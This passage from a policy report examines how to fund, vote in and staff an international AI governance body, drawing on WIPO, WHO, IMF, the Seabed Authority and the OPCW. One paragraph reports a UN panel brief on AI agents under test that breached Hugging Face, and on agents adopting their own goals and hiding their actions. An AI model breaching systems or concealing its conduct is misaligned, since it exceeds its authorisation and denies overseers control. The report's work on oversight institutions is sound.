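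American officials and legislators found other ways to press WIPO, with mixed results. Publicity worked fastest. By July 19, about three months after the story broke, WIPO had announced that it would stop sending computers to any country and hold a review, according to later notes on Intellectual Property Watch's *WIPO Announces New Policy On Assistance to North Korea, Iran* (2012). WIPO commissioned the review from a Swedish police detective and an American, and published their 77-page report. The United States then demanded monthly, quarterly and annual checks on aid to countries under sanctions, and protection for staff who spoke out, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Review Of WIPO Shipments To Iran, North Korea Issued*. The Security Council's sanctions committees provided an outside legal check. In the Iranian case, the committee found that sanctions did not prohibit WIPO's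 assistance but asked WIPO to consult it earlier, according to WIPO (2012).

Removing Gurry proved harder. In 2013 members of Congress urged their government to oppose his re-election, but he was still in office in February 2016, when former officials told a House hearing about the shipments and about retaliation against whistleblowers. Whether the North Korean transfer had broken sanctions or American export law was still not fully resolved, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *WIPO Whistleblowers Describe Technology Transfers* (2016).

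The pressure came mainly from one member and the breach was in dispute, so this was not a case of runaway autonomy. It does show that members can change a programme without changing the organisation's funding. They succeeded because the shipments had become public and computers for patent offices mattered little to WIPO. An AI body would have far more reason to resist pressure to drop its most profitable system.

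WIPO's members also jointly control the fees, because their General Assembly must adopt the budget. Each state has one vote, and decisions need two-thirds of the votes cast, according to WIPO's *IOD GRC Opinion, Building Blocks* (2026). In 2025 the secretariat proposed a "Development Acceleration Fund", which developing countries supported and the United States called an inappropriate expansion without oversight. The members approved the budget, but they renamed the fund, told the secretariat to write criteria for its projects, and required reports on all of them, according to South Centre's *Building Up a Balanced Global Intellectual Property System*. The United States' objection led to closer supervision, but it could not end the fund by withholding its dues.

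### How far fees would insulate an AI body

Suppose fees cover 90 percent of the model body's $2 billion budget. Dues then come to $200 million, and A's 30 percent share falls from $600 million to $60 million, so A can no longer do much harm by leaving. But even if all twenty members withheld their dues together, the body would lose only a tenth of its income, so they could no longer use dues to discipline it.

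An inspectorate is unlikely to reach that position. Curl estimates that compulsory audits of about 45 leading AI companies, at some $200,000 each, would raise around $10 million a year. That would be a useful supplement, but it is only a fifth of his lowest estimate for a body that enforces standards. Charging much more would create another problem, because a licensing body that depended on licence fees would lose money whenever it rejected an applicant.

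Fees also protect a body less when the payers are concentrated in one country. If A's companies pay 40 percent of the fees, and A withholds its dues and forbids those companies to pay, the body loses $720 million in fees and $60 million in dues. That is more than it would lose if it were funded by dues alone. The table shows how long a $1 billion reserve would last in each case.

| Source of the $2 billion | Yearly loss if A stops | Reserve lasts | Yearly loss if all members stop | Reserve lasts |
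|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dues only | $600 million | 20 months | $2 billion | 6 months |
| 90% fees; companies keep paying | $60 million | over 16 years | $200 million | 5 years |
| 90% fees; governments forbid payment | $780 million | 15 months | $2 billion | 6 months |

Governments could therefore regain their joint leverage over the body by banning payments to it, but every important government would have to pass and enforce the ban. This would be even harder if the body sold frontier AI services, because a ban would cut off users in the members' own countries, and hospitals, banks and ministries might depend on those services.

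Income from sales could also exceed the budget. If the body spent $2 billion a year and earned $3 billion, after two years it would have saved enough to run for a year without income. It could also buy more computers and train larger systems without asking members for money. Its staff would have a commercial reason to resist a stop order, because halting a system would stop the income from it. Early signs of trouble would include reserves growing beyond any stated need, computers being ordered before members approved the training run, and safety tests getting shorter as a product launch approached.

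### Endowments and equity

An endowment is a sum that founders pay once and whose investment returns then fund the body. At a return of 4 percent, the model body would need $50 billion, of which A's share would be $15 billion. No government is likely to give that much to a body it has never seen at work. If members did pay, none could later use money to influence the body, alone or together. But the body could then start work that its members had never approved, or a fall in markets could force sudden cuts that no member had caused.

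The same arrangement is much more attractive for a scientific panel. A panel costing $20 million a year would need an endowment of $500 million. It could then offend A without fear for its budget, and its members would risk little by losing financial control of a body that only gives advice.

With equity, states or companies buy shares in the body and usually receive votes in proportion, as they would in the Intelsat for AGI draft, a plan for a US-led project to build advanced AI. Investors cannot easily withdraw money already spent on buildings and chips, but the votes attached to their shares create a risk of capture. If investor A holds 30 percent of the shares and investor B holds 20 percent, A can leave by selling to B, which then owns half. The largest investors also gain leverage whenever the body needs new capital, because they can refuse to supply it or buy more control by supplying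 it. Drafters can require members' joint consent for share sales and limit any one holding. A warning sign would be growth in one state's total stake, including shares held by its companies.

### Reserves, caps and early payment

A reserve gives the other members time to react. In the model body, $1 billion would last 20 months if A left and a year if A and B left together. The WHO's experience suggests that 20 months is a reasonable target. In September 2026, about 20 months after the American announcement, the head of the WHO denied that it was in crisis and ruled out a new wave of cuts, according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti's *В ВОЗ заявили, что новой волны сокращений бюджета не будет* (2026). The WHO had already shed staff and programmes by then, and a 20-month reserve might have let it do so more gradually.

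Somebody eventually has to replace the missing money. China promised the WHO an additional $500 million over about five years, and Switzerland an additional $80 million over four. Their pledges total some $120 million a year, less than a fifth of what the United States had been paying. Other donors were cutting back. *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reported that Germany's draft budget for 2027 reduced spending on global health, while its WHO dues rose only slightly.

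The model body's rules could raise the remaining members' dues automatically when a payer left. To replace A's $600 million, the other nineteen members would each have to pay 43 percent more. B's bill would rise from $400 million to about $571 million, or almost 29 percent of the budget, leaving the body nearly as dependent on B as it had been on A.

A cap on each payer's share prevents this, but either the other members pay more or the budget shrinks. Suppose no member may pay more than 10 percent of the budget. A and B then pay $200 million each, and the other eighteen must pay 60 percent more than before to keep the budget at $2 billion. A middle payer's bill rises from $100 million to $160 million. If those eighteen refuse to pay more, the budget has to shrink to $1.25 billion, because A and B may each contribute only a tenth of the total. The benefit of the cap is that if A left the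 $2 billion body, the body would lose $200 million a year, which a $1 billion reserve would cover for five years.

The cap also has to apply to each programme's budget. A limit of 20 percent on any payer's share of the WHO's whole budget would barely have affected the United States, although it supplied three-quarters of the money for HIV work. Curl recommends rules, proposed by the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas, that would set a minimum number of donors for each project, cap any one donor's share of a programme's budget, and define in advance which conditions donors may attach. For example, a donor might be allowed to restrict its money to vaccines, but not to vaccines made in its own country.

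Funders can also act together. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, propose an international body to watch for AI systems operating outside human control, mainly using public information. They would cap the share of its funding that comes from any one funder or any group of funders in the same region, and they want a governance mechanism able to enforce both caps. They expect most of the first $50 million, spread over two or three years, to come from philanthropists, and philanthropic money for AI safety is concentrated in the United States. Without the regional cap, ten American foundations could supply the whole budget while each stayed under the individual cap.

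Bollinger and colleagues would treat company money given through a foundation as cautiously as a direct payment from the company. They would accept computing power, access to models and seconded staff from AI companies only under agreements that keep those companies from influencing what the body studies or publishes. They are right to cover such help in their rules, because even a body with a perfectly balanced budget can lose its computers if one company withdraws them. But the proposal gives no percentages for its caps, so a drafter would have to supply them.

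Multi-year commitments help mainly when the money arrives early. The WHO's fundraising round for its four-year strategy had collected $1.7 billion in pledges by May 2025, and an event that month added at least $210 million, according to PAHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly concludes*. Pledges make planning easier, but the American arrears show that even a legal obligation may not produce the cash. A stronger rule would have each member of the model body deposit three years' dues with an outside trustee. If A left, its $1.8 billion would remain, and the body would have three years to replace A's dues. But the twenty deposits would total $6 billion, and if the body could draw on them freely, it could ignore a stop order for three years. The members would therefore need a way to freeze the deposits by joint vote.

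### Releasing income by a joint vote

Joint release works the same way for fees and sales. Customers pay into an account the trustee controls, and the trustee transfers money to the body only after the members approve a budget. If each member of the model body has one vote and approval takes a simple majority, A cannot cut off the money alone, but ten members can. The body keeps most of the insulation that fees provide, and its members regain the joint leverage that fees would otherwise remove. WIPO's Assembly already votes on how to spend fee income. An AI body would also need the outside account, because a vote against a budget achieves little if the staff already hold the money.

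The default when members fail to agree on a budget matters as much as the vote. If all spending stopped, a group of ten could hold up inspections or leave model weights unguarded, but if it all continued, a body that builds AI could keep training new systems on last year's budget. The rules could instead let funding for security, inspections and the safe shutdown of systems continue automatically for a fixed period, while requiring a fresh vote to fund new training runs and new computers.

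The body could escape this control by finding income that never passed through the account. It could borrow against future sales, accept computing power from a customer in place of cash, or set up a subsidiary with its own accounts. The founding rules would therefore have to cover loans, payments in kind and subsidiaries, and give auditors access to the body's contracts and computer usage records as well as its bank statements. The government of the country where the trustee's bank is located could also freeze the account without anyone's vote. Splitting the money among banks in several countries would limit how much any one government could block.

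## Setting votes and vetoes

A joint vote over money restrains an international body only if the members can win it. That depends on how the rules count votes, how many votes a decision needs, and what happens when it gets too few. The last matters most for an AI body, because a failed vote may let a dangerous training run continue or keep inspectors out of a data centre.

### Ways of counting votes

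Under unanimity every member has to agree, so each one has a veto. Consensus is similar: the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines it as the absence of any formal objection, as Wolfrum (1995) notes in *The Decision-Making Process According to Sec. 3 of the Annex*. Governments join such bodies readily because nobody can outvote them, but a body of twenty can then act only if all twenty agree. Small organizations and those dealing with security have been more likely than others to choose unanimity, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal literature review. The founders of an AI inspectorate might well choose it too.

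With one vote per state and a simple majority, any eleven members of the model body could pass a decision. The ten small payers and one middle payer could together pass a budget to which they contribute 15 percent. Powerful states accepted equal votes in the UN General Assembly, but they made sure its resolutions would not bind them.

Weighted voting gives some members more votes than others, often in proportion to what they pay. A qualified majority raises the threshold above one half, for example to two-thirds or 85 percent. A higher threshold lets a majority override fewer states, but more states have to agree before the body can act.

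A double majority requires a decision to pass two counts. In the Council of the European Union, most decisions need the support of at least 55 percent of member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Blocking a proposal on the population count takes at least four states, so the three largest cannot do it by themselves.

States can also vote in groups. As Wolfrum described it in 1995, the International Fund for Agricultural Development divided its 1,800 votes equally among industrial countries, oil exporters and other developing countries. The last group had 600 votes no matter how many countries joined it. In other bodies, each group forms a chamber, and a decision fails if any chamber opposes it.

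### Who can block a decision

If a decision needs a share *q* of the votes, a group with more than 1 − *q* can block it, because everyone else together has less than *q*. Under a two-thirds rule, any group with more than a third of the votes can therefore block a decision, and under an 85 percent rule, any group with more than 15 percent can.

Suppose the members of the model body have votes in proportion to their payments. State A then has 30 percent of the votes, State B has 20 percent, the eight middle payers have 5 percent each, and the ten small payers have 1 percent each.

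| Votes needed | Can A block? | Can B block? | Fewest other states that can block without A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | Only with others, such as B | Only with others, such as A | All eighteen |
| Two-thirds | With one middle payer | With three middle payers | Seven middle payers |
| 85 percent | Alone | Alone | Four, such as four middle payers |

A and B can block a measure more easily than they can pass one, but with a two-thirds threshold they need only four middle payers to pass it, since the six together hold 70 percent of the votes. Those six states could then bind the other fourteen. If the four middle payers depend on A or B for chips or military protection, the two powers effectively run the body.

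A headcount test makes this much harder. If a decision also needs the support of 11 of the 20 states, A and B have to win over nine others instead of four. But the test also lets any ten states block a decision, including the ten small payers, which together contribute only a tenth of the money. A might be able to buy their votes cheaply, since it could pay the dues of all ten for $200 million a year, a third of its own dues. The rules should therefore forbid members from paying one another's dues, or at least require them to disclose it.

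Changes in who pays can also affect how easily a member can block a decision. If A left and votes still followed payments, B's share would rise from 20 to almost 29 percent, and B could block a decision requiring a two-thirds majority with the help of one middle payer instead of three. The same would happen whenever A abstained, if the rules counted only the votes cast. A cap on payments can make blocking harder. If A and B could each pay at most 10 percent of the budget, neither could alone block a decision requiring 85 percent of the votes, although they still could together.

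### Vote share and voting power

A member's share of the votes can be a poor measure of its power. In *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, Petróczy (2025) recalls that Luxembourg had a vote in the Council but no influence on the outcome in the early years of what became the European Union. A decision needed 12 of 17 votes. Luxembourg had one, and the other five states each had two or four. The other states' votes in favour therefore always added up to an even number, and never to 11, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would have mattered.

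The Banzhaf index measures how often a member's vote decides the outcome. For each member, it counts the possible combinations of yes votes that win but would lose without that member's vote. Dividing a member's count by the sum of all members' counts gives that member's share of voting power.

Suppose the eighteen other members of the model body vote as one bloc with 50 percent of the votes, and a decision needs more than half. The winning combinations are the bloc with A, the bloc with B, and all three together. The bloc is essential in all three combinations, A only in the one without B, and B only in the one without A. The bloc therefore has three of the five essential votes, or 60 percent of the power. A and B have one each, or 20 percent, although A has 50 percent more votes than B.

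When all twenty members vote separately, there are more than a million combinations. The same method then gives these shares of power:

| Votes needed | A | B | Each middle payer | Each small payer | Combinations that can pass a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 34.8% | 11.8% | 5.1% | 1.3% | 48.6% |
| Two-thirds | 32.7% | 28.9% | 3.9% | 0.7% | 23.2% |
| 85 percent | 12.4% | 12.4% | 7.4% | 1.6% | 2.6% |

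Raising the threshold from half to two-thirds more than doubles B's power without giving it any extra votes. A can often win without B when the threshold is half, but at two-thirds it needs about three-quarters of all the other members' votes to do so. A negotiator for B who cannot get more votes should therefore ask for a higher threshold.

At 85 percent, A gains a veto, but its share of power falls because the index divides power among the members, and B and many small groups can now block as well. The last column shows that hardly any combination can pass anything under this rule. Petróczy found the same effect at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The United States has 23.3 percent of the power when decisions need half the votes but only 2.9 percent when they need 85 percent, the same as Japan, China and Germany. A drafter who relied on the index would miss the most important fact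 about the 85 percent rule, which is that the United States is the only one of these four that can block a decision by itself.

Petróczy calculates that a threshold of 58 or 60 percent would bring each IMF member's power closest to its share of the votes. The calculation assumes that all coalitions of members are equally likely, although allies tend to vote together. In one study that Petróczy reviews, Aleskerov and colleagues accounted for regional and economic ties and found that, at high thresholds, the group of countries led by the Netherlands had more power than the United States. Such results depend heavily on which coalitions a researcher thinks are likely. Counting which members have enough votes to block a decision doesn't require that assumption, so it is a safer basis for writing a treaty.

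### What happens when a vote fails

A veto lets a state block a decision, so its effect depends on what happens when no decision is made. If the body needs a vote to start a training run or continue it for another year, a veto restrains the body. But when members must vote to stop a run or send inspectors, a veto protects whoever is doing the training, and a great power can use it to shield its own laboratories from inspection.

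Drafters can choose the default outcome for each activity. A programme can lapse unless members renew it, or continue until they repeal it. Under a two-thirds rule, the choice greatly changes who can end a programme in the model body:

| Rule | Votes needed to end the programme | Example | Result of deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapses unless two-thirds renew it | More than one-third | A and one middle payer, or seven middle payers | It ends |
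| Continues unless two-thirds repeal it | Two-thirds | Everyone except A | It continues |

Under the repeal rule, the seven middle payers would need almost another 32 percent of the votes. Even A could not supply that much alone, and without A they would need B as well as the eighth middle payer and at least seven small payers. The difference is greater under unanimity, because any one state could end a programme by blocking its renewal or save one by blocking its repeal.

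Lapsing suits a body that builds frontier AI. If its members cannot agree that a large training run is safe, the run does not happen, and the staff cannot wait out their critics. The rule also gives a minority bargaining power, since A and one middle payer could refuse to renew a harmless project until they got an unrelated favour. That drawback may be acceptable if the rule also lets members stop a dangerous project.

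The same rule would be a mistake for inspections. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, and the panel had to close. If an AI inspectorate's mandate expired every year, any blocking minority could close it by refusing to renew the mandate, and the states with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to do so.

The WTO reverses the usual consensus rule for trade disputes, so its members automatically adopt a final ruling unless all of them agree to reject it. Rejection is very unlikely because the state that won the case would have to agree to it. An AI body could likewise let an inspection go ahead unless two-thirds of the weighted votes opposed it. To block an inspection of a site on its territory, B would need other states to supply more than 46 percent of the total vote. A could supply 30 percent, so the two powers would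 still need four middle payers to protect each other, and nine other states if the headcount test applied too.

In the deadlock test from the opening section, inspectors report that a dangerous run is about to begin in B, and the members split. The result then depends on whether B's developer needs a licence to train. If it does, a split vote means no licence, and the run would break the treaty. If the developer may instead train anything the members have not banned, it can lawfully begin the run while they argue.

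### The IMF and the American veto

Each of the IMF's 191 members has a quota, which loosely reflects the size of its economy. The quota sets how much the member pays in, how much it can borrow and most of its votes. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, but the most important ones, including changes to quotas, need 85 percent. The United States has 16.49 percent of the votes, enough to block these decisions on its own. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa together have 14.15 percent, just short of what they would need to do the same.

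In December 2023 the IMF's governors voted to raise every member's quota by half, but the increase takes effect only when members with 85 percent of the quotas have consented in writing. By late October 2025, 132 members with 72.78 percent had done so, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). The United States was not among them. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* puts the American share of quotas at 17.43 percent. Its share of votes is slightly lower because every member also gets some basic votes. Even if every other member had consented, the total would have been only 82.57 percent of quotas.

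The delay is striking because the United States would lose no influence. The increase would leave its voting share and veto unchanged, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*. But Congress has to approve the increase, and in April 2026 the head of the IMF was still hoping it would do so that year, Reuters reported in *IMF's Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure 'scary' lending firepower* (2026). A government with a veto can therefore block a change without deciding to, because its legislature has not voted. An AI body that needed a great power's consent to respond to a new danger could wait just as long.

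The IMF's executive board has kept the proposed quota increase alive by extending the deadline for consent, which takes only a simple majority. In May 2026 it extended the deadline again, to November 15, 2026, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). The old quotas remain in force, and the IMF also relies on loans from its members. In late 2025 its staff described it as adequately resourced, so the deadlock had done little harm by then. Failing to agree was tolerable because the existing arrangement could continue.

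The American veto works in both directions described above. It restrains the IMF, which cannot enlarge its permanent funds without the consent of its largest contributor, but it also protects itself. If the IMF reused the formula from its 2010 review, China would reportedly gain more than 7 percentage points of voting power and the United States would lose about 2.5, according to GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division*. The American share would fall to about 14 percent, too low for a veto, but the change could not pass without American votes.

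Even the IMF changes agreed in 2010 did not take effect until 2016, partly because of delays in the US Congress, according to The Express Tribune's *IMF sidesteps clash with US over funding*. At the World Bank, any shareholder can veto a capital increase that would dilute its share of the votes. Vestergaard and Wade blame this right for entrenching the old distribution.

An AI body would have this problem sooner, because a state's share of the world's computing power can change much faster than its share of the economy. If votes depended on computing power, the rules could require the body to recalculate them every two years and apply the result unless a large majority objected. States whose share of computing power had fallen could then no longer block the change to keep their old share of the votes.

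The American veto does not apply to individual loans, which need only a simple majority. A drafter who abolishes the veto would therefore still have to deal with the informal influence over loans that Stone documented.

### Group voting at the International Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority licenses mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. Its founding treaty, the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, gave each member of its 36-state Council one vote. Industrial states feared, with good reason, that the Council would be hostile to them. Wolfrum expected developing countries to win 22 to 25 seats, and 24 would make a two-thirds majority. A 1994 agreement changed the rules before the Authority began work.

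The International Seabed Authority divides its Council's seats into five categories, according to *Structure and Mandate of the Council*. Four seats go to major consumers or importers of the minerals found on the seabed, four to the states that have invested most in mining it, and four to major exporters of the same minerals from land. Six go to developing states with special interests, such as landlocked or island countries. The Assembly, which includes every member, fills the remaining 18 to balance representation among the world's regions.

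*Agreement relating to the implementation of part XI* (1994) makes the consumers, the investors and the exporters one chamber each, and puts the developing states from the other two categories in a fourth. When consensus fails, most substantive decisions need two-thirds of the votes cast, and a majority in any chamber can block them. Three consumers, three investors or three exporters can therefore block a decision that the other 33 members support.

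The 1994 agreement gave mining applicants even more protection. When the Authority's expert commission recommends an application, the Council approves it unless two-thirds of those voting, including a majority in every chamber, vote to reject it. If 34 of the 36 members vote to reject but two of the four members in the consumers' chamber vote against rejection, that chamber has no majority for rejection and the application succeeds. If the Council makes no decision, the application normally counts as approved after 60 days.

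Industrial states also made sure that nobody could delay mining by refusing to write the rules for it. The Council adopts those rules by consensus, so one member can block them. But if a state whose company intends to apply for a mining licence asks for the rules, the Council has two years to finish them. If it misses that deadline, it must still consider a pending application and provisionally approve it under existing norms. Wolfrum concludes that consensus now protects mining, although it seems to help opponents, because once rules are in place a single member can stop others from tightening them.

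Other changes limited what members could be made to fund and made the mining regime harder to revise. Under the 1982 treaty, the Authority was to mine the seabed itself through a company called the Enterprise, and members had to fund the company's first site. The 1994 agreement cancelled that obligation and required the Enterprise to begin through joint ventures. It also abolished a review conference that could have changed the mining regime by a three-fourths majority. As long as the Authority depends on members' dues, its five largest contributors have seats on a finance committee that decides by consensus, so any one of them can hold up the committee's recommendations.

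For an AI body, group voting has one clear advantage over the IMF's system: it protects leading states without giving any of them a veto of its own. If the United States joined the Authority, it would have a guaranteed seat in the four-seat consumer chamber. It would need the support of two other consumers to block a decision, but only one to save a mining application from rejection. A state trying to capture the body would have to find partners with similar interests, though it would not need many in a chamber that small.

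The default is a much poorer model. If a licensing body for frontier AI copied it, an expert committee could clear a system for release after 60 days without a council decision, or over the opposition of nearly every member. Seabed mining can do lasting damage, but the Council can issue emergency orders to suspend operations that threaten the environment, whereas nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. The rule also makes the committee a target for capture, since it decides by simple majority and the Council can hardly ever overrule a favourable recommendation.

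### Whether great powers will join without a veto

A state that leads in AI can refuse to join and keep building, which would leave the body inspecting only the states that are behind. Supporters of a veto therefore see it as necessary to get the leaders to join. The permanent members of the UN Security Council insisted on having a veto, and in 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over whether one should apply to the control of atomic energy. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) makes a similar argument in recommending a US-led project in which other states would influence only a few decisions, partly because that makes the project more feasible.

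The Seabed Authority gives this argument some support. The United States never joined, even after it had won most of the changes above. UNCLOS Debate's *1994 Agreement does not give U.S. a true veto* objects that the country still could not block decisions alone. But the president sent the treaty to the Senate in 1994 anyway, so some people in Washington must have found the voting rules acceptable. Major trading nations also joined the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's predecessor, in which members had equal votes. Forethought's overview explains that it was mostly a forum for negotiation and easy to leave.

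Opponents reply that a veto would stop the body from acting against the states it most needs to restrain. The Security Council cannot act against a permanent member that votes no, however serious the breach. An AI body with the same rule could discipline Belgium or Kenya but not the two states most likely to train dangerous systems. The other members would then have less reason to obey, and they might reasonably call the body a way for great powers to control everyone else.

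Both arguments are sound, but they concern different decisions. A great power has good reason to demand a veto over new powers for the body, because it might otherwise fund an institution that later acts against it. It has a much weaker case for a veto over being inspected, since its rivals join mainly to find out what it is doing. In the model body, a drafter could separate the decisions like this:

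| Decision | Votes needed | If the members deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Widen the body's mandate | 85 percent of weighted votes and 11 states | The mandate stays as it is |
| Start or renew a large training run by the body | Two-thirds of weighted votes and 11 states | The run does not start, or staff shut it down safely |
| Inspect a site | None, but two-thirds of weighted votes and 11 states can cancel a visit | The visit goes ahead |
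| Suspend a training run in a member state | Inspectors may suspend it for 14 days; 11 of the other 19 states can extend this | The suspension ends after 14 days |

A and B would each have a veto over a wider mandate. To stop an inspection, either would need the support of the other and nine more states, or of an even larger coalition without the other. The 14-day suspension gives the staff some temporary power when members are split, but the rules should forbid the staff to repeat it on the same evidence.

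A great power without a veto could still turn inspectors away, but it would be openly breaking the treaty, and the other members could respond by cutting off shared research or chip exports. If it had a veto, it could block the visit lawfully, leaving them no violation to respond to. The threat of such penalties is weaker than real enforcement, but it discourages secrecy.

If a leading state still refused to join, a temporary veto might be a workable compromise. Intelsat, which built the first global satellite network, had a similar rule in its early years. Its most important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent. After 60 days of deadlock, the extra share fell to 8.5 percent for matters such as budgets and launches, so European members could delay those decisions but not block them indefinitely. An AI body could let a state postpone an inspection for ten days, after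 which only a large majority could cancel it. Ten days might be enough to move some evidence, so inspectors would need power meters or sealed usage logs already installed on site. The threshold for new training runs should never fall with time, because the staff could then simply wait for it to drop.

Separating decisions in this way gives states a reason to relabel them. A state that wanted to protect a programme could call an order to stop it a "change to the mandate", which needs 85 percent. Intelsat's later agreements let the chairman of its board decide whether a matter was procedural or substantive, unless two-thirds voted to overrule him. Under that rule, A and one middle payer in the model body could block a vote to overrule a friendly chair. The treaty would be safer if it listed stop orders and inspections by name and let a simple majority of states overrule the chair.

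## Appointing and removing the head, the experts and the staff

A state that cannot win a vote in an international body may still get its way through the people who work there. The head decides what reaches the board and when, experts write the findings that members debate, and inspectors choose what to examine in a data centre. Voting rules offer little protection against capture if one state can pick these people, end their careers or keep their posts empty.

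### Choosing from a list

Usually one party draws up a list of candidates and another votes on it. Whoever draws up the list can have more influence than the voters. Similarly, the IMF's managing director has more influence over loans than the board that votes on them, because the director controls which proposals reach the board.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to assess research on AI's opportunities and risks. The Secretary-General chose its 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organizations, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington, but they serve in a personal capacity.

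In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved the whole list of nominees to the AI panel by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and the American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, who Ukraine said had close links to Russian state institutions and helped run a state-owned bank.

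Under a consensus rule, the American objection alone would have kept the panel from starting work. Governments voted on a single list, so none could block just one expert it disliked. However, Ukraine could not reject one name without rejecting all 40. The procedure also gives the Secretary-General a lot of discretion, and each permanent member of the Security Council can veto candidates for that job.

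The panel has published two main documents so far. Its preliminary report of July 1, 2026 covered seven subjects, including AI science, the economy, security and human rights, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel warned that by the time governments have clear evidence about AI, it may be too late to act on it. It also found that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle was doubling every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026).

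AI agents that OpenAI was testing breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the panel published a brief on the breach in September. The brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), concluded that the people responsible had overlooked basic cybersecurity, and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. A panel controlled by the United States would hardly have published this about a leading American company. But nobody has to act on the panel's findings, so the United States also had little reason to try to stop publication.

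Funding could become a weakness. The UN gave no new money from its regular budget to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the yearly meeting that discusses the panel's reports, so the meeting relies on voluntary contributions and existing UN support (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). If the panel itself has to look for donors, they could gain the kind of influence donors have at the WHO. Members' outside ties also matter. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. The severity of the September brief suggests that these ties did not protect OpenAI, but they may still have affected the panel's work in other ways.

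### A council of states above the experts

Before the UN settled on this design, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested giving states a larger role. The UN's technology office would propose 15 to 20 experts, and the 40-state council described earlier would approve them. The General Assembly would elect the council for three years, with some seats for each region and an understanding that the leading AI countries would always be on it.

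Morse and colleagues argue that governments will pay more attention to a report if they were involved in it. They would also let any state add a footnote recording its dissent, which is a good way to let a government object without changing the experts' words. Their conflict-of-interest rule is stricter than the UN's practice, since it would bar current employees of governments and companies, and consultants who earn significant sums from them. Former employees could still serve, and each working group could include up to three specialists with industry ties.

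The terms of office are the weak point, because experts would serve for two years and could then ask the council to renew them. Someone who served for six years would twice need the approval of governments whose policies the panel had been assessing. The council would also need a two-thirds majority to approve the experts, so 14 states could reject the list. A guaranteed seat probably would not have won over the United States, which objected to the UN taking on this work at all.

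### Terms and reappointment

An expert or judge who wants a second term has a reason to please whoever can refuse it. In May 2016 the United States vetoed a second four-year term for Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean member of the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes. Raghavan argued in *WTO's first priority is restoring credibility of DSU, AB* that the American statements explaining the veto had damaged the credibility of the whole dispute system. After the veto, any other member who hoped for reappointment had to consider how Washington would view their next ruling.

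A head who serves a single long term doesn't need to please governments to be reappointed. But members cannot reward good work with a second term, and they have to live with a poor choice for longer. Six years might suit the head of an AI inspectorate, since that would outlast most of the governments that took part in the appointment. The head also needs an income after leaving office. Otherwise, a diplomat on leave from a national foreign service still depends on that government for the next job, and a powerful state can use that dependence to apply pressure.

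The terms of a panel's experts should end at different times. All 40 members of the UN panel finish on February 11, 2029, and the panel will be empty if the Assembly has not agreed on successors by then. If experts served six-year terms, with 13 or 14 terms ending every two years, at least 26 experts would remain if member states failed to agree on one group of replacements.

### The removal of José Bustani

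The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that its members destroy their chemical weapons and inspects their chemical industries. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became its first Director-General in 1997. In May 2000 the members reappointed him by acclamation, a year early, for a second term that would run until May 2005.

By early 2002 the United States wanted José Bustani, director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), to leave. It accused him of mismanaging money, demoralizing staff and pursuing initiatives outside his role. The United States paid 22 percent of the OPCW's budget, and an OPCW official described implicit threats to withhold the rest of that year's dues if he stayed, according to Brugger (2002), in *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative*.

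Bustani was also trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have opened the country to his inspectors while Washington was making its case for war. John Bolton, a US under secretary of state, led the campaign against him. According to the Sun Journal, a former Bolton deputy later said that the plan to send inspectors to Baghdad was a particular reason Bolton felt Bustani had to go. At the time, an American official had called this explanation "silly".

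Some of the complaints had substance. The OPCW was carrying out only 55 percent of its planned inspections that year, although Bustani blamed a budget the United States had imposed. Trevor Findlay ran VERTIC, a London research centre on arms control verification. He called the American effort "ham fisted" but thought the organization's management and transparency needed much improvement, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002).

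American diplomats first asked Brazil to have Bustani resign and to reassign him. When that failed, they asked the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council to call for his resignation. Seventeen members voted for the motion, five voted against and 18 abstained. The motion needed two-thirds of the whole Council, or 28 votes, so it failed. The United States then gathered enough support to call a special session of all the OPCW's member states.

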